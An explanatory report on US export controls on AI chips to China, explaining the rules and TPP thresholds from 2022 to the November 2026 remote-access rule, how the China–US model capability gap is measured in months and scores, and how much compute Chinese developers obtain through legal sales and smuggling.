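# Do chip export controls keep Chinese AI behind? The evidence on compute, the capability gap and lasting lead time

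## What do the export controls restrict, and how are they meant to slow Chinese AI?

Since October 2022 the United States has required a government licence to sell China its most powerful AI chips, or the machines and parts China could use to make such chips itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces these export controls. For most of this period BIS has reviewed applications for China under a "presumption of denial", so exporters could expect a refusal even though the sales were not formally banned. One of the controls' several purposes is to keep Chinese AI behind American AI by limiting the computing power, or compute, that Chinese developers can get.

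### Chips, memory and the machines that print them

An AI model like the ones behind ChatGPT is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and running it mostly means multiplying tables of numbers. An AI chip can do thousands of the steps involved at once, while an ordinary processor does only a few. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) traces how processors designed for computer graphics came to be used for this work. The American company Nvidia dominates the market, and the three generations of its chips that matter here are Ampere (the A100), Hopper (the H100, H200 and H20) and Blackwell. Huawei's Ascend line is the best-known Chinese alternative.

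Developers need the chips for training, which fits a model's parameters to data, and for inference, which is running the finished model for users or research. Both take many chips at once. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). One H100 working at 40 per cent of its rated 16-bit speed would need about 800 years to perform that many operations. Ten thousand would need about a month if they worked as a single machine. Each chip handles a slice of the data or of the model and must pass its results to the others before the next step can begin, so a slow connection between chips (the interconnect) leaves expensive processors idle.

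Inference is often limited by memory instead. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it takes 13 chips just to hold the model. For every word of output, the chips must also fetch the relevant parameters from memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) eases the problem by stacking memory chips beside the processor and connecting them to it over a very wide path. Even so, Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips doubled every 1.43 years, while the size and bandwidth of their memory doubled only every 3.3 to 3.4 years.

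Export controls also cover the lithography machines used to make chips. These machines project a circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer with light, and a finer pattern lets a factory fit more computing on a chip for a given amount of power. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest patterns. A factory without them can approach the same fineness by exposing a wafer several times with older machines, but this costs more and produces more defective chips. Controls on finished chips take effect immediately, while controls on lithography and other factory equipment work over years by limiting what China can make for itself.

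### 2022 and 2023: finding a line that holds

The rule of 7 October 2022 required a licence for chips that passed both of two thresholds: a processing speed of 4,800, in a unit that multiplies operations by their length in bits, and a data transfer rate of 600 gigabytes per second with other chips. It also restricted equipment for China's advanced chip factories and the help that Americans could give them. *BIS Imposes New Controls Targeting China's Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Industries* (2022), a legal analysis published on Mondaq, pointed out that BIS had not restricted older, "mature" chips. It also noted that the United States was acting without its allies, and that the long-term effect would depend on their cooperation.

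The controls applied only to chips that met both thresholds, so a seller could avoid them by keeping a chip below one. Nvidia lowered the A100's interconnect speed to 400 gigabytes per second, left its processing speed unchanged, and sold it in China as the A800. It modified the H100 in the same way to make the H800.

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed this loophole with its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), in force from 17 November 2023, which dropped interconnect speed as a test. Processing speed now counted by itself, measured as total processing performance (TPP). BIS also added a test for performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without it, a designer could split one large chip into several small ones, each under the TPP limit, for the buyer to recombine. *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger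 Yard* (2023), an article by lawyers on Mondaq, explains that BIS also extended the licence requirement to 43 countries to stop resale through third parties, and added more kinds of factory equipment to the controls, apparently to match new Dutch and Japanese restrictions.

### How to compute TPP

The formula multiplies the number of operations per second, in trillions, by the length of each operation in bits. The US control text, as reproduced in Gomsa (2026), counts a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, and uses the highest result for a chip that works at several bit lengths. It also requires the speed for "dense" matrices, which excludes the shortcut of skipping zeros. Nvidia's advertised figures often include that shortcut and are therefore twice as high.

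At 16 bits, then, a chip reaches the 4,800 limit at 300 trillion operations per second (300 × 16 = 4,800). Nvidia rates the A100 at 312 trillion, which gives a score of 4,992, just over the limit. The standard server version of the H100 performs 989.5 trillion, which gives 15,832, more than three times the limit. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China after the 2023 rule, performs 148 trillion and has a score of 2,368.

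| Chip | Dense 16-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | TPP | Over 4,800? | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | Yes | 0.32 |
| H100 | 989.5 | 15,832 | Yes | 1 |
| H200 | 989.5 | 15,832 | Yes | 1 |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | No | 0.15 |

The H20 was designed to stay under the 2023 rule's limits. The rule also had a lower band, which began at a TPP of 2,400 for chips of moderate density and at 1,600 for chips with a density of 3.2 or more. The H20 has a TPP of 2,368 on 814 square millimetres, a density of 2.9, so it falls below the first threshold on TPP and is not dense enough for the second to apply.

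The last column rates each chip in H100-equivalents (H100e), the unit analysts usually use to count a mixed stock of chips. One H100e is the amount of any chip that matches one H100 in 8-bit computing speed. The H20 is rated at 0.15, so by this measure a Chinese company needs nearly seven of them to replace an H100. The unit is convenient but somewhat misleading, because it leaves out memory. An H200 counts as one H100e although its memory is larger and faster than the H100's, and the H20 also has more memory bandwidth than an H100. That bandwidth does little to make up for the H20's slow computing in training, but it makes the chip far better for inference than 0.15 suggests, because during inference a chip spends much of its time fetching parameters.

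### Memory, the Diffusion Rule and the H20

On 2 December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the controls to memory. Its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024) required a licence to export high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Until then, as lawyers noted in Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory*, the hardware controls had targeted processors, and a Chinese chip designer could still buy the memory to go beside its own processor. The same package added 140 organisations to the Entity List, the US trade blacklist. It also extended US jurisdiction over foreign-made chipmaking equipment. A Dutch or Japanese machine could fall under US rules because it contained a single US-origin chip, and BIS told exporters to presume that every such machine contained one.

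In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule that would have extended chip controls from a list of risky countries to the whole world. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (the AI Diffusion Rule) would have sorted countries into tiers, capped sales to many of them and controlled the parameters of the most advanced closed models. The general compliance date was 15 May 2025, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' trade body, objected strongly. Its *SIA Comments on AI Diffusion IFR* (2025) called the rule a worldwide quota system that would cover mainstream products regardless of their use or the size of the cluster. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that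 it would not enforce the rule, and no replacement followed for eighteen months. The older restrictions on China stayed in place throughout. In 2026, BIS confirmed that companies headquartered in China still needed a licence for advanced chips wherever they took delivery, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

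In April 2025 the administration closed the gap that had allowed H20 exports to China. It told Nvidia by letter that the H20, and any chip with comparable memory or interconnect bandwidth, now needed a licence. The letter did not change the published thresholds, but by sending it the administration conceded that limiting TPP alone was not enough. By the summer it had reversed itself and promised to grant H20 licences.

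### The opening to the H200

In December 2025 President Trump announced that he would also allow sales of the H200, a chip more than six times as fast as the H20. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), effective on 15 January 2026, put this into law by replacing the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips below 21,000 TPP and below 6,500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth. The H200 qualifies, at 15,832 TPP and 4,800 gigabytes per second, but Nvidia's Blackwell data-centre chips do not.

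The relaxation comes with many conditions. An exporter must certify that its shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of what it has shipped to American customers, and that the sales will neither delay American orders nor use factory capacity needed to fill them. An independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample from each shipment. The buyer must screen its own customers, and the exporter must list any remote users from China and a few other countries. The relaxation applies only to chips going from the United States to users in China or Macau, so the presumption of denial still holds if a Chinese company wants the same H200 for a data centre in Malaysia.

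Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the change could shrink the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. These ratios are consistent with comparing a top chip of about 56,000 TPP with the H20 and then with the H200. They compare single Nvidia chips and don't account for how many a Chinese buyer might obtain. The rule's ceiling is also above the H200. A chip just under 21,000 TPP, such as AMD's MI325X, which the rule also names as an example, would narrow the gap to about 2.7 times. BIS can still refuse any application, so in practice the gap may stay wider than 3.54 times.

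### November 2026: renting as well as buying

All these rules governed the movement of hardware, so a Chinese developer could still rent chips abroad over the internet. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had advised that providing computing capacity fell outside its regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the user. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) says that, as a result, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips, and data centres there sold computing time to China.

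The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) now requires a licence when a supplier knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million TPP (total processing performance), at one site or across sites that operate as a single pool. If a data centre starts serving such customers after the chips have arrived, its owner or operator needs a licence too. Systems that only recommend products or content to consumers are exempt. The rule also adds a licence requirement for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is American-owned, and formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule.

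The allowance of 12 million TPP covers 758 H100s, at 15,832 TPP each. The Vanguard USA (2026), citing the news site TechCrunch, puts it at about 750 H100s or H200s. For chips rated at 56,000 TPP, it covers about 214. At 40 per cent of their rated speed, 758 H100s would need nearly thirteen months for the training run of 10^25 operations described above. A Chinese company can therefore still rent enough chips from one provider for experiments or a modest service without triggering the rule, but hardly enough for a frontier model, meaning one near the highest capability reached anywhere.

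The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Its text makes it effective on publication in the Federal Register, which was scheduled for that day, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that it was published and took effect then. Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the threshold must obtain a licence within a 90-day grace period, which ends on 17 February 2027. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access* instead has the rule itself starting after 90 days. Most reports date the rule to 16 November, when BIS filed the text for public inspection, a day after the date on its press release.

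BIS's 2023 wording covers chips "for an entity" with headquarters in China. In the rule's preamble, BIS maintains that this always included chips in data centres where such a company remotely used more than half of the computing power. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that BIS advises companies that read the wording more narrowly to disclose their violations. Many of these companies had good reason for the narrower reading, given what BIS had previously told the cloud industry.

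### What officials want, and what Beijing objects to

US officials have given more than one aim for the controls. In October 2022 BIS cited China's ability "to produce advanced military systems including weapons of mass destruction", make military decisions faster and commit human rights abuses. A few weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, had said America should keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. By December 2024 the stated purpose included AI itself. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* summarises it as delaying China's advanced AI and impairing its domestic chip industry. The H200 rule of January 2026 cites American technological superiority as a reason to sell, while the November rule again aims to deny access, so as to undermine Chinese companies' ability to train advanced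 models on American chips.

These aims imply different tests. If the worry is a Chinese military system that needs a certain amount of compute, the controls succeed only if they hold China below that amount, however large the American lead. If the worry is whether the United States stays ahead, China can acquire a great deal of compute as long as the United States acquires more, and there is at least a case for selling China second-best chips.

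Beijing rejects the security rationale altogether. After the first rule, its foreign ministry accused Washington of abusing export controls to preserve American technological hegemony. In December 2022 China filed a complaint at the World Trade Organization (WTO), arguing that the United States had stretched the concept of national security to cover protectionism and was disrupting global supply chains. Washington replied that the WTO was not the place to judge national security issues. China also retaliated a day after the December 2024 rules by banning exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, metals that makers of chips and munitions need.

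### The chain from chips to advantage

To keep China behind, the controls rely on a sequence of effects. Chinese developers get fewer chips and therefore have less compute, so they produce weaker models, or equally good ones later. The American lead then lasts longer than it would have, and the United States gains something of value from the extra time. Compute appeals to policymakers as a target because, in Ansari's summary of the literature, it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable: large data centres draw conspicuous amounts of power, sellers can withhold chips, and anyone can count operations. Algorithms and data are much harder to restrict.

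Any of these steps can fail even if the others hold. Restricted chips may reach China anyway. Ansari observes that the controls assume someone can verify who uses a chip after its sale and detect its diversion through third countries, but provide no way to do either. US suspicions about Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, concern this problem. If the chips do stay out, China's compute may still grow through rented capacity, domestic chips or large numbers of weaker ones. A shortage of compute may not make Chinese models proportionally worse, since developers can improve their algorithms or train on the outputs of stronger American models (distillation). If Chinese models do arrive late, the delay may have other causes, such as less money or a later start, in which case the controls have not lengthened the American lead. Even if the controls do lengthen the lead, its value depends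 on how Americans use it before an equivalent Chinese model appears.

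## How far behind are Chinese models, and how is the gap measured?

Most measurements in months put the best Chinese models four to nine months behind the best American ones since early 2025. Other figures make the gap look much smaller. In October 2026, Bloomberg Intelligence, the financial news company's research arm, put it at 3 per cent. Both kinds of figure come from benchmarks, standard sets of tasks for scoring AI models, but they measure different things.

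The score gap is the difference between the scores of each country's best model on a given date. If the American model solves 80 per cent of the tasks in a benchmark and the Chinese one solves 76 per cent, the gap is four percentage points, or 5 per cent of the American score. The time gap in this example is the number of months since an American model first scored 76 per cent. On a chart of scores over time, the score gap is the vertical distance between the two countries' lines, and the time gap is the horizontal distance.

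The time gap is more useful here, because the controls are meant to cause delay and a month means the same thing on every benchmark. The score gap can also more than double while China falls no further behind in time. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds that its index of the best models' capability has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. These models work through a problem at length before they answer. For models without reasoning, the rate is 6 points a year. A six-month delay therefore equals a gap of 3 points at the slower rate and 7 at the faster one.

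### How Epoch AI counts the months

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. Epoch estimates the ability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together, so it can compare models that were tested on different benchmarks. It fixes the scale by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) explains that a single fixed set of tests can't compare models over several years, because every benchmark suits a particular era, and the ones that separated the models of 2023 are too easy for those of 2026.

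To compare the two countries, Epoch AI takes these steps:

1. For each country, list every model that had the country's highest ECI when it came out. Drop the first model on each list, because it probably leads only because the data start in January 2023.
2. For a given day, take the score of the best Chinese model available.
3. Find the last time the leading American model was no better than that, counting scores within one point as equal.
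4. Record how long ago that was, repeat for every day, and take the average.

On 25 July 2025, for instance, Alibaba released a version of its Qwen3 model that scores 145.3. It had caught up with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came out in late March and scores 144.0, so the gap was four months. OpenAI's o3, released in April, was still more than a point ahead at 146.8. The measured gap grows daily and drops when a stronger Chinese model appears. No Chinese model reached o3's level that autumn, so the gap had grown to eight months by late November.

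Epoch finds that the gap has averaged seven months since 2023 and ranged from four to 14 months. The longest gap ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023.

These figures stop in December 2025, but a later set of Epoch AI scores runs to May 2026. The table below uses the later scores to show how long each American level went unmatched by Chinese models, again counting a score within one point as a match. The figure in the GPT-4 row is Epoch's own.

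| American model | ECI | Release | First Chinese match | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 126.0 | March 2023 | May 2024 | 14 months |
| o1 | 142.8 | December 2024 | May 2025 (DeepSeek-R1, updated version) | under 6 months |
| o3 | 147.3 | April 2025 | December 2025 (DeepSeek-V3.2) | 7.5 months |
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | August 2025 | April 2026 (Qwen 3.6 Plus, GLM-5.1) | 8 months |

On these numbers, the lag was shortest in spring 2025 and had lengthened somewhat a year later. But differences of a month or two are unreliable. The same model, DeepSeek-V3.2, scored 144.6 in the earlier edition of the index and 146.5 in the later one, and according to the earlier edition it had not matched o3.

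### Why eight points became four months

Epoch's 2026 analysis deals with a related gap, between open-weight models, which anyone may download, and closed ones, which developers keep on their own servers. From 1 January to 28 May 2026, according to Epoch AI, the best open model trailed the best closed one by an average of 8 ECI points and four months. Those two results do not match at the rate of progress given above. To convert points into months, divide by the yearly rise and multiply by 12:

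8 ÷ 14 × 12 = 6.9 months

At 15 points a year, a gap of about 8 points equals a lag of 6.4 months. As a rough check, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are also about 8 points apart, and OpenAI released them eight and a half months apart.

Most of the mismatch comes from Epoch's rule for deciding when one model has caught up with another. ECI scores are uncertain, so Epoch recalculates the index many times, each time from a random sample of the benchmark results (a method called bootstrapping). An open model counts as level with an older closed one if it scores higher in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations, so it can count as having caught up when it is probably still behind. When Epoch requires the open model to have the higher score outright, the average lag becomes six months.

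In late May 2026, for example, the best open model was Kimi K2.6, from the Beijing company Moonshot, with a score of 151.6, and the best closed model was GPT-5.5 Pro, with 159.4. Closed models had passed 151.6 on 18 November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro with a score of 153.5, so on scores alone the open models were just over six months behind. But Gemini 3 Pro is less than two points ahead of Kimi K2.6, and each score has a margin of error of several points. Under the 5 per cent rule the two probably count as equal, in which case the gap is measured from a later date and is shorter.

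The small remaining difference arises because the conversion assumes the frontier rises steadily, when it rises in jumps. Six months is the better central estimate, and four months is close to the shortest lag consistent with the data.

Both figures measure the lag between open and closed models, which is not the same as the gap between China and the United States. Epoch's previous study put the average open–closed lag at three months between January 2023 and October 2025, while its China–US average for nearly the same period was seven months. The difference arises partly from the lenient 5 per cent rule and partly because some of the best open models in the early years were American, above all Meta's Llama series. By 2026 the leading open models were Chinese and the leading American models were closed, so the two gaps had become nearly the same. They could diverge again if an American company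 released a very strong open model, or if a Chinese company kept its best model closed.

### The dispute over CAISI's eight months

The US government measures the gap itself through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated. CAISI (2026) put the model about eight months behind the frontier, level with GPT-5. DeepSeek's own results had shown it level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old.

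CAISI's method comes from the design of school exams, where it is called item response theory. It treats models as students and tasks as questions, and estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task. The chance that a model solves a task is then

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

so a model has an even chance at a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI reports ability on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800. A difference of 460 points multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93 per cent of the tasks that DeepSeek's model has an even chance of solving.

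CAISI used nine benchmarks from five fields for this test. These are seven of them:

| Benchmark | Field | Access | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | Public | 100% | 97% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | Public | 96% | 90% |
| FrontierScience | Science | Public | 79% | 74% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | Public | 81% | 74% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cyber | Public | 71% | 32% (estimated from a sample) |
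| PortBench | Software | Private | 78% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | Semi-private | 79% | 46% |

The two models look almost equal in mathematics because both are close to full marks. When a test becomes too easy, or saturated, scores bunch together near the maximum. Even on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the six-point gap is larger than it looks, because DeepSeek's model gets ten questions in a hundred wrong and GPT-5.5 gets four.

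GPT-5.5 scores about 80 per cent on both software tests, while DeepSeek's model scores 74 on SWE-Bench Verified and 44 on PortBench, a gap that saturation doesn't explain. SWE-Bench Verified is public, so developers can prepare for it, while only CAISI holds the PortBench tasks. Such preparation need not be cheating. According to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, many companies buy training data aimed at the benchmarks on which they trail. The article describes the resulting scores as genuine but predicts that GLM-5.3, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), will be narrower than its American rivals. Distillation may also raise scores on familiar tasks more than general ability. DeepSeek's model also did badly on CTF-Archive-Diamond, a public set of hard hacking puzzles for which DeepSeek had not reported results, so the secrecy of test tasks doesn't fully explain its low scores.

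The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* questioned CAISI's result. It suggested that the agency probably had a political agenda, and noted that the gap was widening on CAISI's chart but had stayed about the same on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. CAISI does have an institutional interest in the answer, since NIST describes it as a key part of the effort to "secure and advance American leadership in AI". Outsiders cannot rerun PortBench, and the result also depends on how the tests are weighted. CAISI gives each of the five fields equal weight, so the three tests on which DeepSeek's model did worst make up half of the total. Giving more weight to mathematics and science would have produced a smaller gap.

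On the other hand, CAISI committed to its tests before it saw the results. It also ran the model on its own servers and reproduced DeepSeek's published GPQA score, which makes a faulty set-up unlikely. Others have reached similar figures. Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment found Chinese models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones, according to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*. By the ECI scores above, a Chinese model first matched GPT-5 in April 2026, the month of DeepSeek's release. Eight months is therefore a credible estimate of the gap that spring. The evidence that the gap is widening is weaker, because it depends on trend lines drawn through a few leading models.

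CAISI's next evaluation, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), found a smaller gap. CAISI judged the model, released on 16 June 2026, similar overall to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. That gap is two months shorter than the one for DeepSeek V4 Pro, but CAISI had also changed the tests. The new set left out ARC-AGI-2, where DeepSeek's model had trailed by 33 points. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42 per cent, no better than DeepSeek's 44, while GPT-5.5 scored 78. In mathematics, GLM-5.2 scored slightly higher than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on two of the three tests and slightly lower on the third, but all the differences were within the margin of error.

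### Hacking as a special case

Several of the most precise figures cover only cyber ability. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) compared open and closed models on 70 tests of specific hacking skills. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, quotes the institute's conclusion that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed like closed models from four to seven months earlier, whereas the lag was six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2 performed most like Claude Opus 4.6, which was 4.3 months older. The lag was somewhat longer on cyber ranges, where a model must carry out a long attack on a simulated network.

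In Epoch's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry uses a special version of the ECI that covers only cyber benchmarks. He finds that GLM-5.3, the best open model on this index, is level with the closed models of six to seven months earlier. This is a good measure of how soon strong hacking tools become available for anyone to download, but it doesn't show how far Chinese AI trails in general. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported this more broadly, as a gap "in intelligence" of six to seven months between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5.

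Long tasks can also reveal a gap that short ones hide. Moonshot's Kimi K3 came out on 16 July 2026 with published scores close to those of the best American models. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 notes that one of those models, GPT-5.6 Sol, was only seven days older, but warns against taking the scores at face value. A week later, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported a test in which models had to attack a simulated company network in 32 steps. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 to step 11, and the best American models to between steps 28 and 29. On another test, with 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, the leading models gained full control of the program in 20 cases on average and Kimi K3 in none. The assessment was preliminary, and its estimate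 of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability has a wide margin of error because it relied on those 41 tasks alone.

### Gaps of 3 per cent and gaps of 18 points

Headlines usually quote percentage gaps, which are harder to interpret. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, as reported by Business Today, declared the gap "effectively closed", with Anthropic's top model ahead by just 2.7 per cent in March 2026. Earlier editions took this percentage from Arena, a website where users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. Only the differences between ratings are meaningful, so a percentage of a rating means very little. If the 2026 figure has the same basis, 2.7 per cent of a rating near 1,500 is about 40 points, and users would prefer the leading model's answer about 56 per cent of the time. Users also vote for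 the answers they like, which may not be the ones that took the most ability. In July 2026, Kimi K3 became the first Chinese model to top Arena's coding ranking, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*.

Bloomberg Intelligence measures the gap with LiveBench, a ranking built on questions, puzzles and tasks. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports a gap of 15 per cent earlier in 2026, about 9 per cent in May and 3 per cent after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. TNW's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* gives the June figure of 6 per cent. The latest figure compares DeepSeek's score of 81.1 with 83.4 for Anthropic's best model. The difference is 2.8 per cent of the score, but if the points are read as a percentage of correct answers, DeepSeek's model makes about 14 per cent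 more errors. Five models ranked above it, and only three of the top 15 were Chinese. The steady fall from 15 to 3 per cent is evidence that Chinese models improved on these tasks. It is unclear how many months the gap represents, because Bloomberg Intelligence does not say when an American model first scored 81.1.

Artificial Analysis combines results from a range of tests into its Intelligence Index, which can be used to measure the gap in both score and time. In June 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 was about 17 per cent ahead of GLM-5.2 on the index, and an American model had reached GLM-5.2's level about four months earlier. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 both scored 60 in August, which put them three points behind Claude Opus 5. By late November the gap was 18 points, with Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 47.

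The jump from 3 points to 18 in three months doesn't measure how the gap changed, because Artificial Analysis revised its method in the autumn. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 13 points less than its predecessor, Kimi K3, which makes sense only if the scale had changed. Tom's Hardware notes that Chinese models did worse on some of the added tests, including one that tracks how often a model makes things up. American companies had also released stronger models, and the published totals can't be used to separate the effect of those releases from the effect of the new method.

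### Which date counts

Every time gap above is based on model release dates, but a company may finish a model long before releasing it. Epoch AI warns that leading closed labs don't always release their most capable models, for safety, business or competitive reasons, so its figures may understate the gap. thezvi's *GLM-5.2 Is The New Best Open Model* estimates a gap of four to seven months for GLM-5.2, but only by counting from public release and ignoring Anthropic's more powerful Mythos models.

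Chinese companies can hold models back too. Z.ai, for example, delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights because of the cybersecurity risk. Release dates therefore misstate the gap by the difference between American and Chinese delays. If American labs typically wait three months to release a finished model and Chinese labs wait one, the American lead in finished models is two months longer than the lead in released ones. Nobody outside the companies has good data on either delay, but release dates become a less reliable guide to what American labs have as those labs grow more cautious about releasing their strongest systems.

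The timing of an evaluation can also make the gap look smaller. CAISI and others usually test a Chinese model soon after it comes out, when the gap is smallest. Epoch's daily average also includes the months between releases. An eight-month lag at release is therefore a worse result for China than an eight-month average.

### Has the gap widened or narrowed?

The gap was 14 months in early 2024 and has narrowed a great deal since, but it has shown no clear trend since the beginning of 2025. The ECI scores suggest that the lag grew from under six months in spring 2025 to about eight in spring 2026, and Epoch's open–closed measure also rose slightly, from three months to four. Several strong Chinese models then came out in summer 2026. UK AISI's cyber tests and the LiveBench scores show the gap shrinking, and CAISI's estimate fell from eight months to six, though CAISI used a different set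 of tests.

There is little evidence for the autumn. Tom's Hardware suggests that the gap could reach nine months if Chinese labs lose access to rented chips and to distillation. Claude Fable 5.2's large lead on the Artificial Analysis index is consistent with a wider gap, but the change of method makes it hard to say how much wider. The best estimate of the gap in general ability for mid-2026 is about six to eight months. It is more likely to be at the higher end of that range on unfamiliar or private tests, and nearer four months on public ones.

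## How much advanced compute do Chinese developers still obtain from abroad?

Since 2022, about 72 per cent of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* calculated these shares from customs records in October 2026. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a similar share for China at the end of 2025. Its central estimate of smuggled chips equals about a third of China's compute and 3 per cent of the world's, which puts China's share of world compute at about 9 per cent, or roughly two million H100 equivalents.

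Both figures count only the chips inside China. If a Chinese company trains a model in Malaysia, the chips it uses count as Malaysian. Epoch AI notes that most frontier developers, wherever they are based, don't own the chips they use. So the 10 per cent figure understates what Chinese developers can use, by an amount that depends on how much they rent abroad.

Epoch AI reviewed more than 1,600 job postings at six leading Chinese AI companies and concluded that the companies still rely on Nvidia, although Huawei has, on paper, overtaken it as China's main source of compute. Chinese developers can get foreign compute by buying the reduced-performance chips that Washington allows, buying smuggled chips, or renting chips located abroad.

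### Legal sales: many chips, little computing power

Epoch AI estimates that about one million Nvidia chips were legally delivered to China in 2024, mostly H800s and H20s. That is five times the number of Ascend 910B chips that Huawei reportedly made that year. Most of the Nvidia chips were probably H20s, because the H800 had needed a licence since late 2023. But a million H20s provide only as much computing power as 150,000 H100s.

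China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s between the chip's introduction in 2024 and the ban of April 2025, according to Epoch AI. That is about 1.5 million chips at $12,000 each, or about 220,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) at $82,000 each. In the largest smuggling case so far, each H100e cost about $18,000 at the manufacturer's price, and Epoch AI estimates that smuggled goods sell for 1.5 to 2 times that price. A buyer who wanted to train models could therefore get more than twice as much compute for the money on the black market. The difference is smaller for inference, which benefits from the H20's fast memory.

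Washington lifted the H20 ban in July 2025, but Beijing then restricted imports of the chip. It may be doing the same with the faster H200. Fernholz reports in *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China's most powerful AI models* that about 600,000 H200s are reportedly in Hong Kong, and that observers disagree about why China has not cleared them. Those chips would add the equivalent of 600,000 H100s, nearly three times as much compute as all the H20s.

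### How Epoch AI estimates smuggling

Epoch AI makes two estimates of how many chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025 and combines them. One is based on chips leaving the legitimate supply chain, and the other on chips reaching buyers in China. Since every smuggled chip does both, the two estimates measure the same total. They cover only chips physically moved into the country.

The diversion estimate starts with a list of known cases, drawn from indictments and press investigations. Together they involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Epoch AI then makes three adjustments:

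1. It discounts the two largest cases, because some of the chips may never have reached China. For the server maker Supermicro it assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion worth arrived, and for the cloud company Megaspeed anything from none to 50,000 chips.
2. It takes off roughly another 20 per cent for false or exaggerated reports.
3. It divides the result by the share of all smuggling that has come to light. Its median assumption is 25 per cent.

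The middle of each range gives a rough idea of how this works. After the first step, about 190,000 H100e remain, and the other two give

190,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 610,000 H100e

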